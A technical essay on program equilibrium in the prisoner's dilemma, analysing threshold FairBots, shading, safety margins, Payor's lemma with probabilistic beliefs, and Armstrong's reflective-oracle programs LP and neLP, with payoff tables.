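If θ is 0.91, PrudentBot defects. The ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates 10% of the time, so PrudentBot's owner expects 1.3 and the other player 0.9. The surplus share is 0.05, so a difference of 0.01 in the threshold loses the players 95% of the surplus. The strict check also leaves PrudentBot's owner worse off, since cooperating would have earned 3.

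The note is inconsistent about what happens when θ is exactly 1 − ε. The wording of the proposition implies that PrudentBot defects, but according to the proposition's proof and the note's main theorem, it cooperates. The proof is right, because PrudentBot accepts any probability of at least θ, and here the probability is exactly θ.

The main theorem covers FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot with threshold θ, and the ε-grounded FairBot. If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of these programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. The players therefore don't have to agree on whether to use proofs or simulations. Among these programs, the threshold matters only when PrudentBot plays the ε-grounded FairBot, because the others all defect against DefectBot with certainty.

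A designer who doesn't know the opponent's ε could set θ to 1/3, which works for every ε up to 2/3. PrudentBot would still exploit CooperateBot, but it would miss some other chances to gain an extra point. For example, suppose a program always cooperates with PrudentBot and tosses a fair coin against DefectBot. PrudentBot scores 3 points against this program if θ is 1/3, and 4 if θ is 0.6.

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Oesterheld's PrudentBot is unexploitable at every θ because it still requires proof that its opponent is certain to cooperate in their match. The threshold applies only to a hypothetical match against DefectBot.

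### Why a cut-off invites shading

An opponent can exploit the threshold FairBot because it tolerates some chance of defection in the match it is actually playing. A player who cooperates with probability q expects 4 − q if the threshold FairBot cooperates and 1 − q if it defects. The best reply, called shading, is therefore to cooperate with probability exactly θ, just enough to pass the test.

If θ = 0.9, a player who shades by cooperating with probability 0.9 gets 3.1, while the threshold FairBot's owner gets 2.7. Each would get 3 from full cooperation. Two threshold FairBots fully cooperate with each other, but they are not an equilibrium for any θ below 1, because either player could gain by shading.

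A player who expects this can submit a program that also shades. It cooperates with probability θ if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability at least θ, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program each cooperate with probability θ, because a proof that each cooperates with at least that probability would make both do so, and Löb's theorem again guarantees that such a proof exists.

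This pair is an equilibrium. Against a shading program, cooperating with probability θ gives a payoff of 1 + 2θ. Cooperating more often lowers that payoff because the program gives nothing more in return, and cooperating less often makes the program defect, which leaves a payoff of at most 1. The surplus share is θ.

| θ | Payoffs if only one player shades (shader first) | Surplus share | Payoffs if both shade | Surplus share |
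|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.01, 2.97 | 0.995 | 2.98, 2.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 3.1, 2.7 | 0.95 | 2.8, 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5 | 0.75 | 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 3.67, 1 | 0.67 | 1.67, 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 3.8, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4, 1.4 | 0.2 |

The loss from shading is proportional to the tolerance, so with a threshold of 0.99 it is at most 1% of the surplus. With a threshold below 1/3, the program's owner could get less than the 1 point that DefectBot guarantees.

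Shading also makes it harder for independently written programs to cooperate. Suppose player 1's shading program uses a threshold of 0.9 and player 2's uses 0.95. Player 2's program requires more cooperation than player 1's ever gives, so it defects. Player 1's program then defects too, and the surplus share is 0, although both players wanted nearly the same outcome. Two threshold FairBots with these thresholds would cooperate fully.

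A program can also cooperate with a different probability from the one it requires of the other program. For example, player 1's program could cooperate with certainty if it finds a proof that player 2's cooperates at least half the time, while player 2's program cooperates half the time if it finds a proof that player 1's is certain to cooperate. In equilibrium, player 1 then gets 1.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. Tennenholtz's programs reach the same payoffs by comparing texts. Programs that use proofs don't need identical texts, but the players still have to agree on the probabilities.

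### Thresholds and unavoidable errors

Some tolerance is necessary if the programs can make errors. Suppose that each program's final move flips with probability 0.01, and that proofs in PA can take this into account. No program then cooperates with a probability above 0.99, so two ordinary FairBots never find the proof they need. Both select defection and cooperate only when an error flips their move. Each player's expected payoff is 1.02, and the surplus share is 0.01.

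Two threshold FairBots with θ = 0.99 solve the problem. Each cooperates with probability 0.99, which gives each player 2.98 and a surplus share of 0.99. This pair is also an equilibrium, because a program that cooperates as reliably as it can only just passes the test and would fail if it cooperated any less often.

| θ | Surplus share with a copy | Payoff with a copy | Best payoff from shading |
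|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.02 | no gain |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.98 | no gain |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 3.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 3.07 |

Designers may not know the exact error rate, and setting θ too high loses many more points than setting it too low. At θ = 0.991, the programs lose almost everything. At θ = 0.95, the opponent can gain 0.04 points by shading, which makes the threshold FairBot's owner lose 0.12 points.

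### What a safety margin does

A cautious designer might instead want a program to cooperate slightly less often than its opponent. Suppose the program calculates the opponent's probability of cooperating, subtracts a margin δ, and cooperates with that probability, or defects if the result is negative. With δ = 0.01, it cooperates 99% of the time with CooperateBot and 89% of the time with an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time.

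Two such programs always defect against each other, however small the margin δ is. If player 1's program cooperates at all, player 2's must cooperate more often by δ, but the same rule then requires player 1's to cooperate more often than player 2's. These conditions can't both hold. With δ = 0.01, for example, one program would lower its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.99, the other would respond with 0.98, and so on down to zero.

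Löb's theorem can't prevent this, because it guarantees a level of cooperation only if a proof of that level would make the programs cooperate at least that often. A proof that both programs cooperate with probability at least 0.9 would make two shading programs with θ = 0.9 cooperate that often, but it would only make programs with a margin of 0.01 cooperate with probability at least 0.89.

The margin programs fail to cooperate with each other. This outcome isn't an equilibrium, because either player could switch to CooperateBot and get 2.97 instead of 1.

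Grounding can restore some cooperation. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise applies the margin. If c is the probability that each program cooperates, then

c = ε + (1 − ε)(c − δ)

as long as c is at least δ. The solution is

c = 1 − δ(1 − ε)/ε.

This is at least δ whenever ε is at least δ. If ε is smaller than δ, the programs cooperate only outright, so c = ε. The surplus share is again c. The table shows the results for a margin of 0.01.

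| ε | Surplus share | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 2.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

The factor (1 − ε)/ε is the average number of nested simulations in a chain of ε-grounded FairBots. When ε = 0.1, this number is 9, so a 1% margin reduces the surplus by 9%.

One can also reach 0.91 from below. Each program provably cooperates with probability at least 0.1, because it cooperates outright with that probability. Given this, the other program cooperates with probability at least 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.181. Repeating the step gives 0.254, then 0.32, and the sequence approaches 0.91.

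A program that simulates its opponent gets a single move, not a probability, so it can't subtract a fixed margin. It could instead be cautious by defecting 1% of the time when the simulated opponent cooperates, which has the same effect as errors that turn cooperation into defection. Two such programs cooperate 92% of the time with ε = 0.1 and 50% of the time with ε = 0.01.

A margin can also arise by accident. Suppose two shading programs each require a cooperation probability of at least 0.9 from the other and aim for exactly 0.9 themselves, but each final move flips with probability 0.01. Their actual probability would be 0.892, slightly below the requirement, so both defect. Aiming for 0.91 solves the problem because it raises the actual probability to about 0.902.

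### Responses that preserve full cooperation

A tolerant program can avoid both shading and the collapse caused by a margin. Suppose it cooperates with probability r(q) when it can prove that the opponent cooperates with probability q. The opponent expects 1 − q + 3r(q). For this never to exceed the 3 points from full cooperation, r(q) must satisfy

r(q) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)/3.

If the opponent's probability of cooperating falls short of 1, the program's own probability must therefore fall short by at least a third as much. The ε-grounded FairBot's condition 3s > 1 is the same requirement for a steady response, but this version also covers programs whose response jumps at a threshold. To reach full cooperation with a copy of itself, the program must also be certain to cooperate when its opponent is, so r(1) must be 1.

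The table gives the probability that each program cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with probability q. The last two columns show what happens when both players submit the same program.

| Program | q = 1 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.9 | q = 0 | Surplus share with a copy | Equilibrium with a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Threshold FairBot, θ = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
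| Shading program, θ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | yes |
| Margin of 0.01, no grounding | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | no |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.91 | 0.1 | 1 | yes |
| Two-step program | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| *Highest response that doesn't reward shading* | 1 | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.667 | | |

The two-step program combines FairBot with the shading program. If it can prove that the opponent cooperates with certainty, it does the same. If it can prove only that the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.9, it cooperates with probability 0.9. Otherwise it defects. The program fits Mennen's definition of a randomising agent. A designer could add more steps to make the response smoother.

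Players can also use this program to leave the shading equilibrium one at a time, without either player losing anything. If both use shading programs with θ = 0.9, each gets 2.8. Suppose player 1 switches to the two-step program. It can't prove that player 2's program is certain to cooperate, so both programs cooperate with probability 0.9 and each player still gets 2.8. If player 2 then switches too, both payoffs rise to 3. Programs that compare texts don't allow such a gradual switch.

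Mennen uses a similar construction to prove a general theorem. The theorem starts from any equilibrium in which each player submits a single agent. If a different, Pareto-optimal set of probabilities would leave every player at least as well off, each can submit a new agent that follows those probabilities when it has proof that the others will too, and otherwise acts as the old agent would. A player who deviates only brings back the old equilibrium, so they gain nothing.

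In the general case, the fallback takes some care because the old agents may also base their moves on proofs about each other, but they now run inside new agents whose first search has failed. Mennen solves this by having the old agents reason under the added assumption that no proof of the better plan exists.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* uses an anonymous oracle to get a graded response without proofs. Each player receives a random prediction, which is "cooperate" with the same probability that the opponent cooperates. ProbabilisticFairBot copies this prediction, so it cooperates as often as its opponent does.

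When two copies of ProbabilisticFairBot play each other, any probability of cooperation would make their predictions accurate. The post selects one using a long hypothetical sequence of moves, in which one player starts with an empty prediction and the players then take turns responding. ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates when the prediction is empty, and each later move copies the one before, so both copies always cooperate. They would always defect if the program defected on an empty prediction.

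A margin would be just as harmful here. If each program ignored 1% of the cooperation it saw, the sequence would have only a 37% chance of still being cooperative after 100 moves, and less than a 1% chance after 500. In the long run, both programs would always defect.

The post calls ProbabilisticFairBot unexploitable because it never cooperates with a higher probability than its opponent. This is a stricter standard than never cooperating with a program that always defects. The threshold FairBot meets only the weaker standard, which leaves it open to shading. Any program that meets the stricter standard and fully cooperates with its copy is in equilibrium with that copy, since its probability of cooperating, r(q), is at most the opponent's probability, q. But equilibrium doesn't require the stricter standard. At q = 0.9, a program can cooperate with a probability of up to 0.967 without rewarding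 the opponent for shading.

A comment on the post questions whether the predictions are realistic, because real players would have to calculate them without an oracle. They would also have to verify that the other player follows the same scheme, which would require an argument like the one that makes FairBots cooperate. The commenter concludes that the players might as well use that argument to cooperate directly.

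### Tolerance about which program the opponent is

Duclaux and colleagues apply a threshold to a different kind of uncertainty, about which program the opponent is. Their TauDupocBot receives a list of programs that the opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. For every program on the list, it looks for a proof that the program would cooperate if told for certain that its opponent was TauDupocBot. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof and cooperates if the total is at least α, the caution parameter.

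For example, suppose the list gives a probability of 0.6 to another TauDupocBot, 0.3 to CooperateBot and 0.1 to DefectBot. The first two pass, and their probabilities add up to 0.9. The program therefore cooperates if α is 0.9 and defects if α is 0.95.

This tolerance can lead to a lower payoff than that of the threshold FairBot, which never cooperates with a program that always defects. If TauDupocBot's opponent is the DefectBot on the list, TauDupocBot cooperates anyway and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues note that TauDupocBot can now be exploited, because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs that passed.

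An opponent that passes the test may still defect. The test assumes the opponent knows it is facing TauDupocBot, but in the actual game the opponent also has only a list of programs it might be facing, and it may not find enough reason to cooperate.

A PrudentBot with an overly strict threshold of θ = 1 defects against every ε-grounded FairBot, however small ε is. Too much caution has a similar effect in the experiments of Duclaux and colleagues, where programs with α = 1 can sustain full cooperation only if each can identify the other exactly.

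## What happens when confident belief replaces proof?

The threshold FairBot cooperates with an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time, but it still needs an exact proof of that figure. If the opponent is complicated, it may not be able to find such a proof. A program could instead use whatever evidence it has to assign a probability to the opponent cooperating. The simplest program of this kind, a belief-based FairBot, cooperates if that probability is above 0.9 and otherwise defects.

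A belief gives less protection than a proof, because a proof in a sound system, such as the one Duclaux and colleagues use, is never wrong. A program that acts on a well-calibrated belief above 0.9 can be wrong up to one time in ten, and it gives opponents a reason to shade, just as the threshold FairBot does.

The larger problem is that two belief-based FairBots may not cooperate with each other. If both expect cooperation, they cooperate, and if both expect defection, they defect. Their expectations are correct either way. Nothing in the programs favours one outcome over the other, so the surplus share could be 1 or 0. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection when the programs rely on proofs, but not when they rely on beliefs.

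### Where Löb's argument breaks

Let B(P) mean that the program assigns P a probability above a fixed threshold t, such as 0.9. If Löb's theorem held for beliefs, a program that believed "if B(P), then P" would have to believe P.

As Demski (2025) points out in *Comparing Payor and Löb*, one can be confident that one's belief about something is accurate without thinking that the thing is likely. Suppose a program assigns rain tomorrow a probability of 0.2 and knows this. It is then certain of the statement "if I assign rain a probability above 0.9, it will rain", because it knows the first half is false. It still doesn't expect rain. The same reasoning doesn't work for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). To show that a statement has no proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

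The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a rule for combining proofs: if P → Q and P both have proofs, so does Q. An earlier post, Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), works out what happens to this rule when beliefs replace proofs. Suppose the program assigns both P → Q and P a probability above 0.9. There are only two ways for Q to be false:

- P is true and Q is false, which makes P → Q false and has a probability below 0.1.
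- P is false, which also has a probability below 0.1.

The probability that Q is false is therefore below 0.2, so the program can only conclude that Q has a probability above 0.8. In general, two beliefs with probabilities above t support a conclusion with a probability above 2t − 1. At t = 0.5 this lower bound is 0, so the beliefs give the conclusion no support.

In the argument for two FairBots, Ψ meant "if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate". The belief version means "if B(Ψ), both programs cooperate". A program that assigns probabilities above 0.9 to both Ψ and B(Ψ) can conclude only that mutual cooperation has a probability above 0.8, but the programs require more than 0.9 before they cooperate. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 doesn't help, because the same reasoning then guarantees only a probability above 0.6.

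No confidence would be lost if the program were completely certain of its own beliefs. But Löb's argument would need the system to prove that this certainty holds in general, which leads to a contradiction. Demski's example is a "probabilistic Liar sentence" λ, which means "λ has a probability below 0.5". Suppose the system could prove that whenever the program assigns a statement a probability of at least 0.5, it is certain that it does so. If λ had such a probability, the program would be certain that λ is false and would have to assign it 0 instead. So λ has a probability below 0.5. But that is what λ means, so the system has proved λ and must give it a probability of 1.

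Demski's 2025 post adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile in practice. Small differences between proof systems can decide whether two programs cooperate, as with PrudentBot, which needs an axiom stating that PA is consistent. Someone who thinks PA is very probably sound, with or without this axiom, would not expect adding it to matter so much.

### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch (2023) uses a different result, due to James Payor, to prove that a group of programs cooperates. Payor's lemma is:

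If PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then PA proves P.

Let P be the statement that everyone cooperates. Then □P → P means that if there is a proof of P, everyone cooperates. Löb's theorem only requires □P → P to be provable. Payor's lemma has the stronger requirement that everyone cooperates if there is a proof of □P → P. Critch describes the members as checking whether the group is trustworthy before joining. His argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

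Demski showed in 2023 that the lemma also works for beliefs, provided that the proof system can reason about the program's probabilities using two rules:

- If the system proves P, it also proves that P has probability 1.
- If the system proves P → Q, it also proves that Q is at least as probable as P.

Under the second rule, if P provably implies Q and the program believes P with confidence above t, it also believes Q with confidence above t. For example, a die that shows a six shows an even number, so "even" is at least as probable as "six". Confidence doesn't drop, because the implication is proved and not just likely. Löb's argument needs a stronger rule that also covers implications the program merely believes.

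The proof of the belief version assumes that the system proves B(B(P) → P) → P, and goes as follows:

1. The system proves P → (B(P) → P), because a true statement is implied by anything.
2. By the second rule, B(P) → B(B(P) → P).
3. By assumption, B(B(P) → P) → P.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give B(P) → P.
5. The system has now proved line 4, so by the first rule that line has probability 1, which is above t. This gives B(B(P) → P).
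6. Lines 3 and 5 give P.

Only line 2 passes from one belief to another, and it uses an implication that is true by logic alone. Löb's theorem starts from line 4 and must reach P without line 3. The lemma therefore assumes more about the programs and less about the logic.

### Groups with different thresholds

Members of a group may need different amounts of confidence before they cooperate. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, extends the argument to this case. Suppose three programs have thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each program considers the following conditional:

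If E has a probability above 0.95, then E is true.

Each program cooperates if it assigns this conditional a probability above its own threshold. The level inside the conditional is the highest of the three thresholds, so it is the same for every program.

If the conditional has a probability above 0.95, it exceeds all three thresholds, so all three programs cooperate and E is true. This implication is the assumption of Payor's lemma with t = 0.95, so the lemma gives a proof of E. The same reasoning works for any number of programs. If the programs have separate beliefs, "has a probability above 0.95" has to mean that every program assigns at least that much, and the two rules still hold.

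The conclusion is that E is true, not just likely, so according to the lemma the members cooperate with certainty and lose none of the surplus through their tolerance. A proved statement has probability 1, so it would meet even a threshold of 0.999 and would fail only if a member required a probability above 1.

These programs are idealised. Kumar notes that no computer could calculate the probabilities in the logic he uses, and he compares the programs to the perfectly rational agents of decision theory.

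### Can such beliefs be consistent?

Demski was not sure his two rules were reasonable. They are consistent on their own, but only because they allow a program to assign probability 1 to everything, including contradictions. To exclude this, he suggested two more rules. A statement the system can disprove must have probability 0, and the probabilities of P and Q must have the same sum as the probabilities of "P and Q" and "P or Q". He left open whether all four rules are consistent in a language that contains statements like λ.

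We can show that the rules are consistent by building the probabilities in stages. The first stage can use any probabilities. Each later stage assigns 1 to every statement that was true at the previous stage and 0 to every statement that was false. Anything the rules can prove in a finite number of steps is true from some stage onwards, and a contradiction is never true, so the rules can't prove one. Coin flips and other ordinary uncertainties can keep their usual probabilities. But the probability of λ keeps switching between 0 and 1, so consistency alone doesn't ensure that a program's beliefs about itself ever settle.

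Kumar instead used a logic, proposed by Paul Christiano in 2012, that is known to be consistent. In this logic, if the probability of a statement lies strictly between two fractions, the program assigns probability 1 to that fact. The program can therefore determine its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly. It can assign λ a probability of exactly 0.5 because it can't rule out that the true probability is very slightly lower.

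To apply Payor's lemma, however, Kumar also assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. In a comment on the post, Demski gives a counterexample, a statement L that means "L has a probability below 1". If the program assigned L a probability of 0.7, it would assign probability 1 to the claim that L's probability is below 1. That claim is L itself, which contradicts the 0.7. Any other value below 1 leads to the same contradiction, so L must have probability 1. But then L is false, so a sound system can't prove it.

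The objection limits what the group result shows, because Kumar's argument uses the assumption to turn certainty back into proof. Replacing "provable" with "certain" throughout preserves most of the argument, except where a probability exactly equals the threshold. But the conclusion is then only that the programs are certain that everyone cooperates, and L shows that such a program can be certain of something false.

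In October 2024, Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and saying readers should not take it literally, although he still stood by some of its core intuitions. Demski's own version doesn't use the disputed assumption.

### Payor's condition against DefectBot

A program that cooperates with its copy also needs to protect itself from defectors. A program based on Payor's condition does this when the condition is about proofs. In the two-player version, the program cooperates if it can prove "if there is a proof that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". The 2026 post *Is there only one FairBot?* shows that this program is equivalent to the ordinary FairBot in provability logic, the standard logic for statements about proofs. The two programs make the same move against every opponent, so the new one can't be exploited either.

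The new condition does make it easier to see why two copies cooperate. Suppose program 1 defected. It would then have no proof of its conditional, so there would be a logically possible scenario in which program 1 provably cooperates but program 2 defects. In that scenario, program 2 has no proof of its own conditional, so there is a second scenario, nested in the first, in which program 1 defects. But program 1 provably cooperates in the first scenario, so it can't defect in the nested one, and we reach a contradiction after only two levels.

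The equivalence with FairBot depends on Löb's theorem, which is built into provability logic, so the equivalence may not hold for beliefs. Comments on Critch's post suggest what can go wrong. Each member of the group he describes looks for a proof of "if E is provable, then E". One commenter noticed that this statement is also true if E is not provable, so a member that could prove there was no argument for cooperation would cooperate anyway. Others replied that Löb's theorem prevents this, because the system can never prove that E has no proof.

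Nothing prevents it when the condition is about beliefs. Suppose a program with the belief version of the group rule plays DefectBot:

1. The program can prove that DefectBot defects, so it can prove that E, the statement that both cooperate, is false.
2. A statement that the system can disprove has probability 0, so the program can prove that it doesn't assign E a probability above 0.9.
3. The conditional "if E has a probability above 0.9, then E is true" therefore has a proof, because its first half is false.
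4. The conditional has probability 1, so the program cooperates.

DefectBot gets 4 and the program gets 0. Besides the two rules in Demski's proof, this argument uses only the rule that disprovable statements have probability 0, which any sensible set of probabilities must satisfy.

The program behaves like CooperateBot against practically every opponent, not just DefectBot. Suppose it correctly determines whether it assigns E a probability above 0.9. If the probability is above 0.9, the conditional is at least as probable as E, so it passes the test and the program cooperates. Otherwise, the first half of the conditional is false, so the conditional passes and the program still cooperates.

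The table compares the four rules, assuming that the programs have accurate beliefs and know what they believe. The first number in the last column is the payoff of the program that uses the rule.

| Condition for cooperating | Two programs with this rule | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Proof of "if E is provable, then E" | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
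| Belief above 0.9 that the opponent cooperates | 3, 3 or 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Belief above 0.9 in "if E has a probability above 0.9, then E" | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |

Under the last rule, a program that expects its opponent to defect will cooperate, because the conditional is then true by default. This guarantees that two such programs cooperate with each other, but it also makes them cooperate with DefectBot. They therefore aren't a program equilibrium, since either player could gain a point by switching to DefectBot.

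The two-player version has a different problem, which is that a belief-based program of this kind can't have an accurate belief about its own move against DefectBot. It cooperates only if it is confident that it doesn't expect itself to cooperate. It therefore does the opposite of what it expects to do, which creates the same kind of contradiction as the liar sentence.

A designer could add a second test and have the program cooperate only if it also believes that the opponent will cooperate. This protects it against DefectBot, but two such programs can again correctly expect each other to defect. The designer could instead replace the conditional with the probability that the opponent cooperates given that the program itself does. DefectBot would fail this test. But if the program is certain it will defect, this conditional probability is undefined, because the program assigns zero probability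 to its own cooperation.

Demski's 2025 post also treats the choice of program as unsolved. Critch's rule applies to a known game in which cooperation is already defined, but Demski wanted a procedure that could handle many kinds of decisions. He found a plausible candidate for proofs but none for probabilities. An overview page on the same forum, *Payor's Lemma*, still describes cooperation under uncertainty as something the lemma would provide if the probabilistic version can be made to work.

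### Members that only probably cooperate

So far, every member has always cooperated when its condition held. A commenter on Kumar's post asks what happens if, even then, each member cooperates only with some probability, for example because its programmers made mistakes.

Suppose each of n members cooperates with a probability of at least x once its condition holds. A member fails with a probability of at most 1 − x, and at least one of them fails with a probability of at most n(1 − x). The probability that everyone cooperates is therefore at least

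w = 1 − n(1 − x).

This is the same loss as in Löb's argument, where combining two beliefs above 0.9 left only 0.8.

The members can no longer prove E, the statement that everyone will cooperate, so the comment replaces E in their condition with the weaker statement "E has probability at least w". If the members are confident enough in the new conditional, each cooperates with probability at least x, which makes the weaker statement true. Payor's lemma then proves it. For three members, w is above zero only if x is above two thirds.

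The table shows the guarantee for x = 0.9, along with the actual probability of joint cooperation in two cases where each member cooperates exactly 90% of the time.

| Members | Guaranteed probability that all cooperate | If they fail independently | If they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

With ten members, the guarantee disappears even though each member is fairly reliable. To guarantee joint cooperation with probability 0.9, each member would need to be 99% reliable in a group of ten and 99.9% reliable in a group of a hundred.

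The guarantee is a lower bound on the programs' belief in E, and it doesn't measure how often groups cooperate. In a reply to the comment, Demski stresses that a proof of E would be a strong reason to expect everyone to cooperate. A proof that E has a probability above w shows only that the programs assign E a probability that high, so an observer can use it to predict what will happen only if those probabilities are reliable.

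If they are accurate, the outcome will usually be better than the guarantee. The guarantee is exact only in the worst case, where every failure spoils a different game. Independent failures overlap by chance, which matters little for two members but a lot for ten. Failures with a common cause overlap more. For example, ten programs that depend on the same faulty library would tend to fail in the same games and cooperate in the rest. Members can also be more reliable than the assumed minimum x.

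The amount of welfare lost to these failures depends on the game. If a project succeeds only when all ten members contribute, the joint probability matters, and independent failures would make the project fail about 65% of the time if each member contributes 90% of the time. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, only the individual probabilities matter. Two members that each cooperate 90% of the time therefore achieve 90% of the surplus, even though they are only guaranteed to cooperate jointly at least 80% of the time.

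## Why can programs that seek a Pareto-optimal outcome miss full cooperation?

Most of the programs so far check whether the opponent will cooperate. In *Reflective oracles and superationality*, Stuart Armstrong instead describes a program that changes its move whenever a change by both players would leave both better off. Two copies of it always end up at, or extremely close to, a Pareto-optimal outcome. But an outcome can be Pareto-optimal when only one player is certain to cooperate, so the surplus share can be as low as one half.

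### Reflective oracles

To find out whether both players could gain, the program needs the probability that each player, including itself, will cooperate. If it simulated both programs to find these probabilities, the simulations could go on forever. Armstrong instead uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) define in *Reflective Oracles*. A program can query the oracle about any program M and any probability p. The oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random. M can be a program that consults the same oracle, or even the program making the query.

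The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0 and the answer would be wrong. The oracle can avoid this by answering yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed.

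Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that follows these rules for every program that is certain to halt. Its answers are a fixed point, meaning they are still correct after the programs act on them. There can be many fixed points, and which one the players get depends on the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes a reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point known to all the players.

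Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use the oracle to choose their best move always play a Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Armstrong asked whether programs with a different decision rule could do better.

His programs need probabilities, not just yes-or-no answers. They can estimate a probability by using each question to halve the range of possible values, so ten questions are enough for an error of about one in a thousand, and twenty for one in a million. The remaining error is called δ.

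### A program that looks for joint improvements

Armstrong calls his program LP, for "locally Pareto". In the prisoner's dilemma, it works like this:

1. Ask the oracle for both players' probabilities of cooperating.
2. Check whether both players would certainly gain if both cooperated slightly more often, allowing for the error δ.
3. If so, cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise cooperate with the probability that the oracle reported for LP.
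4. If not, just cooperate with the reported probability.

The probability ε must be much larger than δ. In step 2, both players gain whenever they can both cooperate more.

Suppose the oracle reports that LP cooperates with probability 0.6 and its opponent with probability 0.7. With ε = 0.1, LP would then cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, so the report of 0.6 would be wrong. The same problem arises at any pair of probabilities that leaves clear room for improvement, so the oracle can only report pairs in which at least one player is practically certain to cooperate. The oracle's answers have to be consistent from the start, so LP doesn't approach this outcome gradually.

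LP can fall short of certain cooperation by up to about δ/ε, because its shift is ε times its distance from certain cooperation and the oracle may not detect a shift smaller than δ. This gap can be somewhat larger than the δ in Armstrong's conclusion that LP always ends within δ of a Pareto-optimal outcome. With ε = 0.1 and δ at one in a million, δ/ε is one in 100,000, so the programs lose at most 0.001% of the surplus.

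LP's weakness is that it doesn't check whether its opponent will also cooperate more. Against DefectBot, both players would gain if both cooperated more, so LP shifts towards cooperation even though DefectBot never cooperates. The only consistent report is that LP is practically certain to cooperate. LP gets 0 and DefectBot gets 4, which is Pareto-optimal. Two LPs are never a program equilibrium, because they can't both get more than 3 and either could get 4 by switching to DefectBot.

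### A program that protects its minimum

Armstrong's repaired program, neLP ("non-exploitable LP"), first checks whether the reported probabilities give it a payoff that is certainly below its minimax payoff of 1. If so, it defects. Otherwise it does the same as LP.

Against DefectBot, neLP cooperates with a probability of about δ. If it cooperated much more often, its payoff would be clearly below 1 and it would defect. But it can't always defect, because its payoff would then be exactly 1, and it would go on to LP's steps and sometimes cooperate. The oracle resolves this by answering at random. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, neLP reaches LP's steps in about one game in a hundred and cooperates in about one in a thousand.

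Low payoffs can't make two neLPs both fall back on defection, because the players' total payoff is never below 2. At least one of them therefore follows LP's steps, and Armstrong shows that the outcome must then be Pareto-optimal, up to the oracle's error. Each player also gets at least 1, so the possible outcomes are the two upper edges of the kite of equilibrium payoffs, from (11/3, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, 11/3).

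The table shows what the two programs can get, leaving out the oracle's error.

| Programs | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, LP | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| LP, CooperateBot | 3 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 |
| LP, DefectBot | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| neLP, neLP | 1 to 3.67 | 1 to 3.67 | 0.67 to 1 |
| neLP, CooperateBot | 3 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 |
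| neLP, DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two neLPs can lose up to a third of the surplus, while the oracle's error causes a loss of a thousandth of a percent. A more precise oracle wouldn't prevent the larger loss, because nothing in the programs determines which Pareto-optimal outcome they reach.

An opponent can also take advantage of neLP's low minimum. Suppose a program cooperates 34% of the time, whatever its opponent does. If neLP always cooperates with it, neLP gets 1.02, just enough to avoid the fallback. The only consistent outcome is therefore that neLP cooperates, and the other program gets 3.66. When two neLPs play each other, at least one gets 3 or less and could gain by switching to this program, so two neLPs aren't a program equilibrium either.

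### Demanding more than the minimum

A player could try to get a better deal by raising neLP's minimum payoff from 1 to 2. This works against LP and CooperateBot. But when two such programs meet, mutual defection becomes a consistent outcome. If the oracle reports that both will defect, each program's payoff would be 1, which is below its minimum, so both defect and the report is correct. The players can then lose the whole surplus, even though full cooperation would satisfy both programs.

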